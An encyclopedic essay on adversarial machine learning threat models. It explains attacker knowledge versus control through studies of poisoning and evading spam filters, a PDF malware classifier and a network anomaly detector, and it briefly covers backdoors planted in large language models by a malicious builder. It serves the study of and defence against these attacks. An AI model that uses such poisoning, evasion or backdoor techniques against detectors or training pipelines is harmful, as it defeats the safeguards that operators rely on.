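# Adversarial Information and Adversarial Control in Machine Learning Threat Models

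## What a threat model says about an attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems that have opponents. Spammers try to get past spam filters, intruders try to get past intrusion detectors, and both can study the system and send it data of their own. The analysis of such a system starts from a threat model, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, define as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities". Capabilities consist of what the attacker knows about the system (adversarial information) and what the attacker can change in the data that reaches it (adversarial control), and the two are easy to confuse. Calling a system secure means little without specifying how much of each the attacker has.

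### A spam filter and its vocabulary

Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every Monday on the previous week's mail, which is the training data. Each message is labeled "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail), perhaps by employees pressing a junk button or by a technician sorting messages by hand. The filter works on features, which are measured properties of a message. In the simplest case, each feature records whether a particular word occurs, and the set of all such features is the feature space. SpamBayes, an open-source filter that Berkeley researchers attacked in several studies, uses features of this kind. It gives each word a spam score based on how often the word has appeared in spam and in ham, then combines the word scores into a score for the message.

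The learning algorithm, H, turns the training data into a classifier, f, which assigns a label to any new message. Many algorithms do this by minimising a sum. For training messages x with labels y, they pick the f that makes

Σ loss(y, f(x)) + λ · complexity(f)

as small as possible. The loss measures how badly f does on each training message, and the second term, weighted by λ, discourages needlessly complicated classifiers. A message that an attacker slips into the training data is one more term in that sum, and the algorithm will try to accommodate it like any other.

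The mail that arrives during the following week is the test data, or evaluation data. The filter can make a mistake by letting spam into the inbox (a false negative) or by blocking ham (a false positive, where "positive" means "harmful"). The next Monday, that week's test data become training data, so a spammer's message may both reach an inbox and influence the next classifier.

Most learning methods assume that training data and test data come from the same distribution, which is called stationarity. This assumption justifies choosing f by its performance on old mail. Ordinary mail changes over time, so the assumption is only roughly true, but an attacker who can influence either dataset can break it deliberately. Barreno and colleagues call learning when this assumption is violated "the crux of the secure learning problem".

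### What the attacker wants

Most attackers of the spam filter want it to make one of two errors. An integrity attack aims for false negatives, which let a spammer's mail through. An availability attack aims for false positives, which block legitimate mail. An unscrupulous merchant might use one to keep a competitor's mail from reaching customers. A spammer can also benefit, because the company will switch the filter off if it blocks enough legitimate mail. Other attackers try to extract confidential information about the training data, which is a privacy violation. Goals also range from one particular message (a targeted attack) to any message in a broad class (an indiscriminate attack).

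None of this specifies what the attacker can do. A stranger with a mailing list and an employee who labels the training data may both want the same advertisement delivered, but a defence that stops the stranger may not stop the employee.

### The secure-learning game

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, write the contest down as a game between a defender and an attacker. It has four steps:

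1. The defender chooses the learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures for corrupting data, A(train) and A(eval), possibly with knowledge of H.
3. The learner receives a training set D(train), which A(train) has contaminated, and computes the classifier f = H(D(train)).
4. A test set D(eval) arrives, which A(eval) has contaminated, and the players compare the prediction f(x) with the true label y for every message in it.

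The defender wants an H whose classifiers predict well whatever two procedures the attacker chooses, and the attacker wants procedures that make them predict poorly. The game represents these goals only in step 4, where the predictions are scored. In the 2010 version, Barreno and colleagues add up a cost C(x, f(x), y) over the test set. The high costs fall on false negatives in an integrity attack and on a few messages in a targeted attack.

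The attacker chooses procedures for producing data, and may choose them before the data exist. For the company's filter, A(train) might be "before Sunday night, send forty messages filled with words from a rival's invoices", and A(eval) might be "replace each suspicious word with a synonym".

The attacker's information is what they can consult when choosing or running these rules. The 2010 paper is more explicit about this than the 2011 paper, defining the attacker's test-time procedure as a function of the training set and the trained classifier, A(eval)(D(train), f) in the notation above. In the least restrictive case, the attacker sees both completely. In other settings, the attacker has part of the training set, knows only the family of classifiers that f comes from, or has to send test messages and observe the results.

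In that game, the training-time procedure does not take the finished training set or the classifier as arguments, because neither exists yet when the attacker poisons the data. A poisoner has to work from prior knowledge of the algorithm, the features and the sort of mail the company receives. With weekly retraining, however, the game repeats, and Barreno and colleagues let both players use all information from earlier rounds. The attacker can then use what they know about this week's classifier to poison the training data for next week's.

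A threat model also describes how much control the attacker has over what the procedures produce. An attacker might have full control over a small share of the messages or only a slight influence on many of them; Huang and colleagues call the corresponding formal models insertion and alteration, respectively. There are usually further limits. If a technician labels the training mail carefully, the attacker can write a message but cannot choose its label. The sender of an email chooses its content but cannot fully control its route or arrival time, and has no control over the information that mail relays add on the way. Most analyses concern intermediate cases because an attacker with arbitrary control over all of the training data leaves the learner with little or nothing to learn from.

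In the game, information is the input to the attacker's procedures, and control is the range of outputs those procedures are permitted to produce. Describing an attacker requires specifying both.

### Why neither component is enough

Suppose, for example, that the company's filter adds up a weight for each word in a message and blocks the message if the total is 4 or more. A merchant's advertisement contains "pharmacy" (weight 3) and "discount" (weight 2), and its other words have weight 0. The total is 5, so the filter blocks the advertisement.

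One spammer has a complete copy of the weights. But the merchant insists on the exact text, and the spammer may choose only a three-word greeting from a stock of polite words, none with a weight below −0.2. The best greeting lowers the total to 4.4, so the message will fail. The spammer has perfect information about f and can calculate this before sending anything.

Another spammer may add any ten words to the advertisement but does not know the weights. Suppose the filter has a vocabulary of 50,000 words, of which 200 are strongly typical of the company's real mail and have a weight of −1 each, while nearly all the rest have a weight of zero. Adding two of the 200 would bring the total to 3 and get the message through. Ten words drawn at random will include two or more of the 200 about seven times in ten thousand. If this spammer had the first one's copy of the weights, he could pick two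 of the 200 and get the message through on the first attempt.

An attacker with no control cannot attack, whatever they know, but a lack of information is easier to make up for. A spammer who can add unlimited text might paste in an entire dictionary to include the useful words, which works if the dictionary's spam-like words do not outweigh them. A spammer who can see which messages arrive can learn the filter's weights by trial. Huang and colleagues describe a real attack that uses the dictionary approach on SpamBayes' training data. The attacker knows only the victim's language, that the filter scores words, and that it trains on incoming mail. They send messages containing the language's whole lexicon, and after training on these messages the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam.

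### Causative and exploratory attacks

The coarsest way to divide attackers by control is by whether they can influence the training data. If they can, the attack is causative, commonly called poisoning. Otherwise, the attack is exploratory, and the game no longer includes A(train). The defender learns f from clean data, and the attacker can work only with the test data.

Barreno and colleagues (2010) illustrate the causative case with a spammer who wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends the innocent message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine words, so they are identical to a filter that records only which words occur. If the innocent message enters the training data as ham, the filter learns to pass the pitch. The plan depends on the retraining date, because the filter must train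 on the innocent message before the campaign begins. It would also be harder to prepare the filter this way for a pitch containing "Viagra", a word that appears in much of the spam it has already processed.

The exploratory spammer leaves the filter unchanged and disguises the message, for instance by changing headers or replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms. The practical limits are different here because without feedback the spammer may not know whether the disguise worked, and a heavily disguised advertisement may sell less.

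A causative attacker often controls test data as well as training data and can coordinate the two. In Newsome and colleagues' red herring attack on Polygraph, a virus detector, the attacker plants a meaningless feature in every malicious sample that the detector trains on. As a result, the detector treats the feature as a necessary mark of the virus, and the attacker then releases copies without it. Other causative attackers control only training data. An attacker who poisons a spam filter to block a competitor's mail, for example, cannot edit the competitor's messages.

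The division is a rough description of control because it depends only on whether A(train) exists. A spammer who can place one message in a training set of a million and an insider who can relabel half of it are both causative attackers. The division also reveals little about the attacker's information, although early definitions blurred the line between information and control. In 2006 the Berkeley group defined exploratory attacks partly by their purpose, as attempts to discover information by probing the learner or by offline analysis. By 2010 the definition was simpler, covering attacks that exploit misclassifications and do not affect training. The later definition fits the game better, since a spammer who already knows the classifier has nothing to discover but can still change only the test data.

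### How information and control became separate concepts

Early work on adversarial classification assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier. Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) and studied how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to construct an attack on it.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) introduced the taxonomy from which the causative/exploratory division comes in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*. They discuss both adversarial information and adversarial control, but do not yet separate them. They observe that a number of attacks and defences depend on "the types of information available to the adversary", and they list as open questions how crucial secrecy is, whether full knowledge makes every exploratory attack trivial, and which attacks remain possible with no knowledge at all. Their theoretical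 section analyses an attacker who gradually drags an anomaly detector towards a chosen point, under an "assumption of complete adversarial control". They count knowledge as part of this control, since the attacker supplies all the data and also knows the algorithm, its features and its current state.

Two years later, the group's *Open problems in the security of learning* (Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues, 2008) proposed investigating the value of adversarial capabilities, because an attack's success depends largely on "what types of information and influence the attacker has". In a dissertation of the same year, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) suggested ways to measure the value of information. One could measure how an attack on a particular email improves as the attacker knows more of its words, or count the queries needed to reverse-engineer a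 classifier. Barreno also asked a question that is still a good test of any secrecy-based defence, which is whether a learning system has anything whose concealment would make the attacker's task prohibitively hard, as hiding the key completely protects a good cryptosystem.

The phrase "adversarial control" recurs in Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), in a narrower and more useful sense. Nelson reports that dictionary attacks make SpamBayes unusable "with adversarial control over as little as 1% of the messages", which was 101 messages added to an initial training set of 10,000. Control here is an amount of data, separate from what the attacker knows. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, a dissertation from the same group, explores the effects of increasing "the information or the control available to the adversary".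 "Adversarial information" is the natural counterpart to Nelson's phrase, though the group tends to write "information available to the adversary" or "attacker knowledge".

In the 2011 paper, Huang and colleagues completely separate their analysis of what an attacker knows from their analysis of how an attacker can corrupt data and which classes of data are open to corruption. They also use "capabilities" only for the attacker's power over data, whereas "attacker capabilities" in the 2010 paper covered both knowledge of the algorithm and the power to generate data.

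Papers have never fully agreed on what "capabilities" means. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), defines adversarial capabilities as the amount of information available to the attacker. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) instead follows the 2011 pattern, in which knowledge is what the attacker has access to, capabilities are what the attacker can alter, and the goal is a separate entry. *SoK* (2026), a study of attackers who collude, writes a threat model as a tuple of seven sets that cover objectives, capabilities, knowledge, and access to the model and its training data. Keeping these sets separate makes it possible to define an operation that merges two attackers into one. Readers should check which meaning a paper uses, because a "limited" attacker can be someone who knows little or someone who can change little.

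A threat model can list an attacker's knowledge and capabilities separately and still describe them imprecisely. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* notes that research often treats both as either present or absent. Huang and colleagues had already called for more detail about knowledge, distinguishing degrees of information about the learning algorithm, the feature space and the data.

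## What the attacker knows about the algorithm, the features and the data

### Five things an attacker can know

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, list five things an attacker can know about a learning system, each of them completely, partly or not at all:

1. the training set;
2. the feature representation, meaning the rule that turns a real email or file into a list of numbers;
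3. the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function it produces, for example logistic regression and a linear classifier;
4. the parameters of the trained classifier, such as the weight of each word;
5. feedback from the deployed classifier, such as the labels it gives to some messages.

Feedback is the odd one out, since its main use is to find out about the other four. When Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, condensed the list into a tuple, they kept only those four and treated feedback as a way for the attacker to improve on guesses:

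θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data and X is the feature set. The letter f stands for the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, so it corresponds to H in the secure-learning game, not to the trained classifier. The letter w stands for the parameters and hyperparameters. A hat over a letter means the attacker has only an approximation. For a spammer, D̂ might be a year of mail from the spammer's own inbox, and ŵ might be the weights learned from that mail.

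Biggio and Roli use the tuple to define the three labels that most papers attach to attackers.

| Label | Data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | known |
| Grey-box, similar data | approximated | known | known | estimated |
| Grey-box, different learner | approximated | known | replaced by another | estimated |
| Black-box | approximated | partly known | replaced by another | estimated |

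A typical grey-box attacker collects data resembling the training set and trains a surrogate model, which stands in for the target. The row for a different learner also covers attackers who know the target's algorithm but find it too hard to optimise against, so they prepare the attack on an easier one.

Biggio and Roli also call the black-box setting "zero-knowledge", though they point out that the attacker does know something. Adding code that never runs may hide a malicious program from a detector that reads code, but it has no effect on one that watches what programs do when they run, so the attacker must at least know which kind of detector is in use. Similarly, anyone attacking a network that recognises animals in photographs knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training data were pictures of animals.

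Usage is looser than the table suggests. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, catalogue attacks from the research literature, and their "black-box" evasion attackers include all of the following:

- someone who can query the model and see its confidence in every class;
- someone who can query it and see only the final label;
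- someone who has a reference dataset that resembles the training data;
- someone who has the exact training data.

Some black-box poisoning attackers can even write to the training set. Black-box attackers have in common only that they lack the trained model, so we can infer little from the term about how much an attacker knows, and nothing about how much the attacker can change. An attacker with the exact training data may need only one training run to become a white-box attacker.

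### Algorithm, parameters and random seeds

An attacker who knows only the general type of algorithm can infer which manipulations could work. Adding innocent words can defeat a filter that sums word weights, but not one that blocks every message containing a phrase from a list. Huang and colleagues generally assume that the attacker knows the exact algorithm, which was realistic for an open-source filter like SpamBayes.

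Hyperparameters are the settings that the designer chooses before training, such as the weight λ on complexity, the number of trees in a forest or the learning rate of a neural network. Bitton and colleagues count a network's architecture as a hyperparameter, whereas Biggio and Roli count it as part of the algorithm. An attacker who knows the algorithm but not the hyperparameters can predict which way a poisoned message will push the classifier, but not how far. A large λ typically limits how much any single message can move the weights, so a poisoner needs to know λ to work out how many messages to send.

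For evasion, the most useful knowledge is the classifier's learned parameters, w. An attacker who has these and the feature mapping can run the classifier privately, test any number of modified inputs and, if the classifier has a usable gradient, calculate which small change lowers the score fastest. Also knowing the training data would not help. In their evasion experiments, Biggio and colleagues did not give even the "perfect knowledge" attacker access to the training set.

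Knowing the current parameters is not enough for a poisoner, because they do not show how the classifier will respond to new training data. Take a filter that scores each word by the share of its occurrences that were in spam. The words "invoice" and "gasket" both have a score of 0, but "invoice" has occurred in 1,000 legitimate messages and "gasket" in two. If the attacker gets 100 spam messages containing both words into the training data, the score of "gasket" rises to 100/102, or 0.98, while that of "invoice" rises only to 100/1,100, or 0.09. An attacker who knew only the parameters could not have predicted this difference, because it depends on how often each word had occurred in the training data. Huang and colleagues describe the same weakness in SpamBayes, where a few messages can change a rare word's score because the training data contains so little evidence about it.

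An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and the data also knows the model, because the model is computed from them. In the notation of the game, f = H(D), so anyone who has the raw mail, the rule for extracting features, and H with its hyperparameters can train f. Raw mail alone is not enough, which is why Bitton and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the raw data from one who also knows the exact transformations the designer applied to it.

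Many algorithms also use random numbers, for example to set a network's initial weights or to decide which messages each tree in a forest trains on. If r stands for these random draws, the full computation is f = H(D, r), and an attacker who does not know r will get H(D, r′) instead, where r′ is a different set of draws. How much this matters depends on the algorithm. A support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, minimises a convex function. Such a function has no false minima where training could get stuck, so two runs with different seeds should end with the same decision function, up to numerical error. A neural network's weights will usually differ from one run to the next, even if the networks classify most inputs the same way.

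Huang and colleagues accept that a random component, such as the seed, could be an important secret, but only if it makes a real difference to the result, and many initial states may lead to the same decision function. They knew of no strong guarantee from this kind of randomness in security applications.

Sometimes the attacker can get w without reconstructing it. Bitton and colleagues include the case of a company whose product uses a publicly available model. The attacker can download the model's parameters even if nobody outside the original developer has seen the training data. If the company has trained the model further on its own data, the public parameters are only an approximation, ŵ, but often a close one.

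### Features, and the attack on PDFrate

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing more of these components. The target was PDFrate, an online service that used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees to estimate whether a PDF file was malicious. Each tree was trained on a random sample of files and considered a random selection of features at every branch. A file's score was the percentage of trees that voted "malicious".

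PDFrate computed 202 features from the raw bytes of a file, such as its size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. Its designers had described 135 of these in a technical report and left 67 undisclosed. Šrndić and Laskov wrote their own code to compute the 135, partly by comparing their results with the metadata that PDFrate displayed for test files. They could modify 68 features, raising or lowering 35 and only raising the other 33. They did this by inserting text near the end of the file, in a gap that PDF readers skip but PDFrate did not.

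All the attackers in the study had this knowledge of the features and this control over them. Šrndić and Laskov varied two other things:

- **Training data.** An attacker with this knowledge used the public collection on which PDFrate had trained, with about 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files. An attacker without it used a collection of the same size, which the researchers assembled from files uploaded to a virus-scanning service and PDFs found through Google.
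- **Classifier.** An attacker with this knowledge trained a random forest with PDFrate's settings. An attacker without it trained an SVM.

The attackers used two methods. In the mimicry attack, the attacker copies the feature values of a benign file into the malicious one as far as possible, repeats this with 30 benign files, and keeps the version that does best against a local classifier. In the gradient attack, the attacker repeatedly adjusts the features in the direction that lowers the local classifier's score, while staying close to the region where benign files lie. Both attacks started from the same 100 malicious files, 97 of which originally scored 100%. The attackers did all their preparation offline and submitted only the final versions.

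An attacker who knew only the features reduced the median PDFrate score to about 42% with mimicry and about 34% with the gradient attack. One who also knew the classifier reduced it to 37% with mimicry, and one who knew the features and the training data reduced it to 29% with the gradient attack. An attacker who knew all three reduced it to 28% with mimicry. If PDFrate had classified files as malicious at scores of 50% or above, at least three quarters of the files would have passed in every attack except mimicry with knowledge of the features alone.

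The best attack with the least knowledge was only six points behind the best attack overall. Šrndić and Laskov conclude that feature knowledge was the main factor and that the other two kinds were "helpful but not crucial". The experiment supports the second claim better than the first, because every attacker in it knew the same 135 features. In four of the eight scenarios in their taxonomy, the attacker knows little about the features, but they did not test those four because they knew of no technique for them. The results show that knowing the 135 features was enough, but not how an attacker who knew fewer would have done.

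The attacker who knew only the features got to 34% with an SVM, while the attacker who also knew that PDFrate was a random forest did worse, getting only to 37%. The gradient attack requires a decision function with a gradient, which a random forest does not have, so the experiment had the better-informed attacker use a weaker method. A sensible attacker would have ignored the extra information and used the SVM anyway. Extra knowledge cannot harm an attacker who is free to ignore it, but an experiment that ties each level of knowledge to a particular method can make it look harmful.

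The training data also let the attacker predict PDFrate's score. When the attacker trained the right type of forest on substitute data, the local copy gave the disguised files a median score of 18%, but PDFrate gave them 37%. With the real training data, the local copy gave 29% and PDFrate gave 28%. Accurate prediction matters to an attacker who gets only one attempt or who wants to avoid drawing attention with repeated failures.

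Šrndić and Laskov found that last agreement surprising, given that the training of a random forest is heavily randomised. The randomness, however, should have had little effect. Given the training data, each tree is an independent random draw. If a tree has probability p of voting "malicious" on a certain file, the share of 1,000 trees that do so has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/1000)

which is 1.4 percentage points when p is 0.28. A secret seed is worth very little when the algorithm averages over a thousand random draws.

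The local copy used only 135 of the 202 features, so it is more surprising that its scores almost matched PDFrate's. Undisclosed features often overlap with disclosed ones, and in PDFrate they overlapped extensively. For example, lengthening the author's name changes the size of the file, which changes several features that record the relative positions of keywords. A classifier that lacks one of these features can get much of the same information from the others. That would explain why the scores agreed on ordinary files. Disguised files are a harder test, because the attacker has changed the known features and might have left the hidden ones looking malicious. The scores agreed on disguised files too, so hiding a third of the features gave PDFrate almost no protection against these attacks.

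Some designers may be able to hide their features from an attacker, but the opportunities are limited. Huang and colleagues note that many features are standard for their task, such as single words in document classification, and that an attacker may be able to approximate specially selected features with simpler ones. Designers cannot hide the features of a network that takes images as input, because those features are the pixels.

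PDFrate's designers prepared for an attacker with less knowledge than a real one could obtain, and with more control over the features. They assumed an attacker who knows the average and spread of the six most important features among benign files, and who gives malicious files random values from the same range. They found that adding files altered in this way to the training data was an effective defence. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that the defence worked against that attack, but it provided no resistance to their own mimicry attack, which reduced detection accuracy to below 10%. They also tried the anticipated attack on real PDF files, where it was largely ineffective. Only five of the ten most important features could be modified, and changing one feature had unintended effects on others.

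### What the attacker knows about the data

Data are easier to keep secret than algorithms, since organisations usually have separate reasons to protect them, but outsiders still tend to know something about them. A spammer knows the part of the training set made up of their own messages, and anyone can estimate how often common words occur in business mail.

A poisoner may also benefit from knowing about the evaluation data, such as the words of an email the victim has not yet received. Nelson measured this benefit for SpamBayes, as Barreno had suggested. To make the filter block a particular legitimate email, perhaps a competitor's bid, the attacker sends spam in advance containing words the bid will probably include. In one experiment, the attack messages made up 1% of a training inbox of about 1,000 messages.

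| Share of the email's words that the attacker knows | Classified as legitimate | Unsure | Classified as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The attacker's control is the same in every row. Most of the improvement in keeping the email out of the inbox comes as the share of its words that the attacker knows rises from 10% to 50%. Someone who has seen the competitor's previous bids might well know half the words in the next one.

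Nelson's other measurement of this kind concerns an anomaly detector for network traffic that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed in 2004. The attacker wants a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic intended to overwhelm a victim, to cross a backbone network unnoticed. The detector retrains every week, so the attacker spends the week before the flood sending extra traffic, or "chaff", along the same route. The data came from Abilene, an American research network, in August 2004.

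Every five minutes, the detector receives a vector x containing the volume of traffic on each link. It relies on principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation. The detector treats movement in those directions as normal and looks at what is left over, raising an alarm if

‖P(x − c)‖² > Q

where c is the average traffic, P removes the part of the vector that lies in the normal directions, and Q is a threshold. A flood of size δ on a route adds δR to x, where the vector R marks the links on the route. The leftover part of the flood has length δ‖PR‖. If ‖PR‖ is close to zero, even a very large flood leaves almost nothing to detect. The attacker's aim is therefore to make traffic on the route vary so much during training that PCA includes the route among its normal directions.

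Nelson compared three attackers. All of them knew that the network used this type of detector, but they differed in what they knew about the traffic:

- The uninformed attacker knew nothing about it and added a fixed amount of chaff at random times.
- The locally informed attacker could see the current volume on the link where the chaff entered the network, perhaps through a compromised router, and added chaff only when that volume was above a threshold, typically the average. The further above it was, the more chaff the attacker added.
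- The globally informed attacker knew the traffic on every link for the whole period, including the future, and solved an optimisation problem to decide where and when to add chaff.

A small example shows why it helps to see even one link. Suppose the traffic on a link is 80 half of the time and 120 the other half, which gives an average of 100 and a variance of 400. An attacker can afford chaff equal to 10% of the average, and sends it in bursts of 20 during half of the intervals. If the bursts come at random, the variance rises to 500. If they come only when traffic is at 120, the volume alternates between 80 and 140, and the variance is 900. The amount of chaff is the same in both cases. In general,

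Var(x + a) = Var(x) + Var(a) + 2 Cov(x, a)

where x is now the ordinary traffic on the link and a is the chaff. An attacker who cannot see x cannot make the last term reliably positive.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the simulated floods. When chaff increased average link traffic by 10%, the locally informed attacker evaded detection 28% of the time and the globally informed attacker 38%. The uninformed attacker did worst. Going from knowledge of one link to complete knowledge of the network, present and future, raised the evasion rate by ten percentage points, less than half of what the locally informed attacker gained over no poisoning. Nelson describes the globally informed attacker as impossible in practice and included it to find the limits of the method.

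The comparison is imperfect because the globally informed attacker also had more control and could add chaff to any link in the network. However, the optimal solution added chaff only along the target route, as the locally informed attacker did, so most of the difference between them is probably due to information.

Knowledge of the trained detector would also have helped an attacker choose a route. Even before any poisoning, the detector missed almost all attacks on two of the 144 routes, those connecting Chicago and Los Angeles, because their traffic already lay close to the directions it treated as normal. An attacker who knew this and could choose the route would not have needed to poison anything, while other attackers would have ended up on one of these routes only by luck.

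Nelson then repeated the attacks on a more robust detector called Antidote, which looks for the directions with the greatest spread according to a measure based on medians, so extreme values have less influence. The evasion rate fell by about half for any given amount of chaff, and the globally informed attack went from being the most effective of the three to the least effective. The attacker had optimised the chaff against ordinary PCA, and complete knowledge of the traffic was of little use when the assumption about the algorithm was wrong. Nelson did not test an attack optimised against Antidote, so the result does not show how the robust detector would fare against someone who knew about the change. It does show that the value of knowing the data depends on what else the attacker knows. (All these figures are for a single week of poisoning; an attacker can also spread the chaff over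 several rounds of retraining.)

The percentages in these studies come from old systems. SpamBayes scored individual words, PDFrate was a static model with hand-designed features, and the Abilene traffic is more than two decades old. The more durable result is that, in all three cases, attackers got much of the benefit of complete knowledge from partial knowledge they could plausibly obtain.

### The informed adversary in privacy research

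When attackers want to learn about the training data, researchers often assume they know far more than any of the attackers above did. The "informed adversary" knows the algorithm, the features and every training record except one, z. It also sees the trained model, and tries to find z.

If training involves no randomness, an attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all but one of the training records can find it easy to recover the missing record. Suppose a company announces that the average salary of its 50 employees is 41,000 dollars, and the attacker knows that 49 of the salaries add up to 2,000,000. The missing salary is 50 × 41,000 − 2,000,000, or 50,000 dollars. With a classifier, the attacker can instead train a separate model for each possible value of the missing record, adding that value to the known records each time, and check which model matches the published one.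 This works because the algorithm, features and data together determine the model. If several values produce the same model, the attacker can at least rule out the rest.

The defence is to add randomness that the attacker does not know, and differential privacy is a precise requirement for how much. A randomised training algorithm H is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

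Pr[H(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[H(D′) ∈ S]

A company that wants to publish how many of its employees have a certain illness can add random noise to the count. If the noise has a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|t|) at each value t, changing one person's record changes the probability density of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε, because it changes the true count by at most 1.

The definition compares datasets that are identical except for one record, which is exactly the comparison that an informed adversary has to make. Suppose the attacker has narrowed z down to two possibilities, z₀ and z₁. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after seeing the output are the earlier odds multiplied by

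Pr[output | z₀] / Pr[output | z₁]

and this ratio is between e^(−ε) and e^ε. If the attacker began by thinking the two equally likely, then with ε = 0.1 the model can raise the probability of either one to at most 52.5%. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%. These limits hold however much computing power the attacker has, and they hold even if the attacker knows H in full. The random draws themselves have to stay secret. An attacker who learned them could subtract the noise, or repeat the training with each candidate record as before.

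Researchers assume that the attacker knows all the records but one. Almost no real attacker knows this much, but a designer who releases a model cannot predict what an attacker will know about the other records in five years, after other organisations have published or leaked their data. A proof that depended on the attacker's ignorance of those records could then fail without any change to the model. Biggio and colleagues also use differential privacy to protect the training data of SVMs, because it provides theoretical guarantees.

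A guarantee against the informed adversary also covers attackers who know less if their uncertainty about the other records is independent of z. In that case, the attacker's probability for an output is an average over the possible datasets, and since the inequality holds for each of them, it also holds for the average. But records are often related. Suppose a study of an infectious disease includes ten members of one household, who either all have it or all do not. An informed adversary who knows the other nine results already knows the tenth and learns nothing new from the output. An attacker who knows none of the ten may learn a good deal about each person, because changing the household's status changes ten records at once and the limit on the ratio becomes e^(10ε). With ε = 0.1, that attacker's confidence that a person has the disease could rise from 50% to 73%, instead of 52.5%. Differential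 privacy limits what a person's own record adds to the inference, but the other nine records can still reveal that person's status.

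## What the attacker controls in the training data

In Nelson's experiments on email and network traffic, attackers who knew more did better with the same control, but the kind of control differed between the two systems. The spammer could write whole messages but only a limited number of them, which fits the insertion model. The attacker on the Abilene network could add traffic to every measurement but only in limited amounts, which fits the alteration model.

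### Adding points and changing points

Let D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)} be the training set that the learner would have had without an attacker. In the insertion model, the attacker adds a set A of at most m points, with any content:

D(train) = D ∪ A, where |A| ≤ m

The attacker's share of the training data is then m/(n + m). In some versions the attacker replaces m points instead of adding them.

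In the alteration model, the attacker cannot add points but can change any or all of the existing ones, within a total budget B:

D(train) = {(x₁ + a₁, y₁), …, (xₙ + aₙ, yₙ)}, where ‖a₁‖ + … + ‖aₙ‖ ≤ B

A threat model can also cap the size of each change separately.

The insertion model suits training records that each have a single author, such as emails, program files, product reviews and web pages. The alteration model suits records that the attacker and other people produce together, as on Abilene, where each training point was the traffic in one time interval. The attacker could not create an extra interval, and every interval contained other users' traffic. Huang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could only add traffic, not delay or discard anyone else's, and could not exceed the capacity of the links or falsify the volume reports that reached the detector.

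The wrong threat model can greatly overstate an attacker's power. If the Abilene attacker could write any value into one of a week's 2,016 five-minute intervals, a value 201,600 units too high would raise the week's average by 100 units, although no real link could carry that much traffic. Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. One bad point can do this to an average, while a median can withstand bad data up to half of the total.

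A spam filter that only records whether a word occurs is less exposed in this respect, because one email can change the count for any word by at most one. But one email can contain many different words. Suppose 10,000 ordinary messages contain 300 different words each, which gives three million word occurrences, and 101 attack messages contain 90,000 each, which gives about nine million. The attacker has then written about 1% of the messages but 75% of the word occurrences. A limit on the number of messages therefore does little to restrict the attacker's share of the word occurrences unless message length is also limited.

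### Labels, classes and the training process

Neither model specifies who chooses the labels. Huang and colleagues assumed that people who use SpamBayes to filter their own mail would not mislabel it on purpose, so an attacker would have to trick them. It is hard to trick someone into calling an advertisement legitimate, but easier to get them to call a strange message spam, even if it is full of words from legitimate mail. They therefore ruled out attacks that needed spam labeled as legitimate mail ("ham") and studied availability attacks. They note that many users of web-based mail services, by contrast, may be malicious and may mislabel messages deliberately. The Abilene detector used no labels, so an attacker might be able to aim for either kind of error.

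Outsiders are usually also limited in which classes of training data they can influence. They can produce spam or malware, but they cannot add to a company's genuine internal mail. An insider might be able to alter both classes.

An attacker who cannot set labels can still submit examples that mislead the learner even when an honest person labels them correctly. This is called clean-label poisoning, and it exploits differences between the information available to the labeller and to the learner. For example, a spammer can send an innocent message made of the same nine words as a later sales pitch. The employee who labels the message reads a sentence, but the filter records only which words it contains. With images, the attacker might change the pixels of a dog photograph so slightly that people still see a dog, while the network computes nearly the same internal features as it does for a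 particular photograph of a cat. Training on the altered picture with its correct label then pushes the network towards classifying that cat as a dog. Checking the labels will not reveal the attack, because they are all correct.

Some attackers control more than the data. A contractor who trains a model for someone else chooses the algorithm H as well as the training set, and can deliver any classifier f. This matters particularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Most research on backdoors has assumed an outsider who poisons 5% of the data or less, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). A malicious model builder can poison all of it, so a defence that works at 5% may not be adequate. The paper calls the outsider's setting "black-box" and the builder's "white-box", so it uses the terms to describe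 control, whereas Biggio and Roli use them to describe knowledge.

### The attacks on SpamBayes

The Berkeley group's attacks on SpamBayes require very little control over the training data. The attacker is an outsider who can only send mail, and the recipient correctly labels all of that mail as spam.

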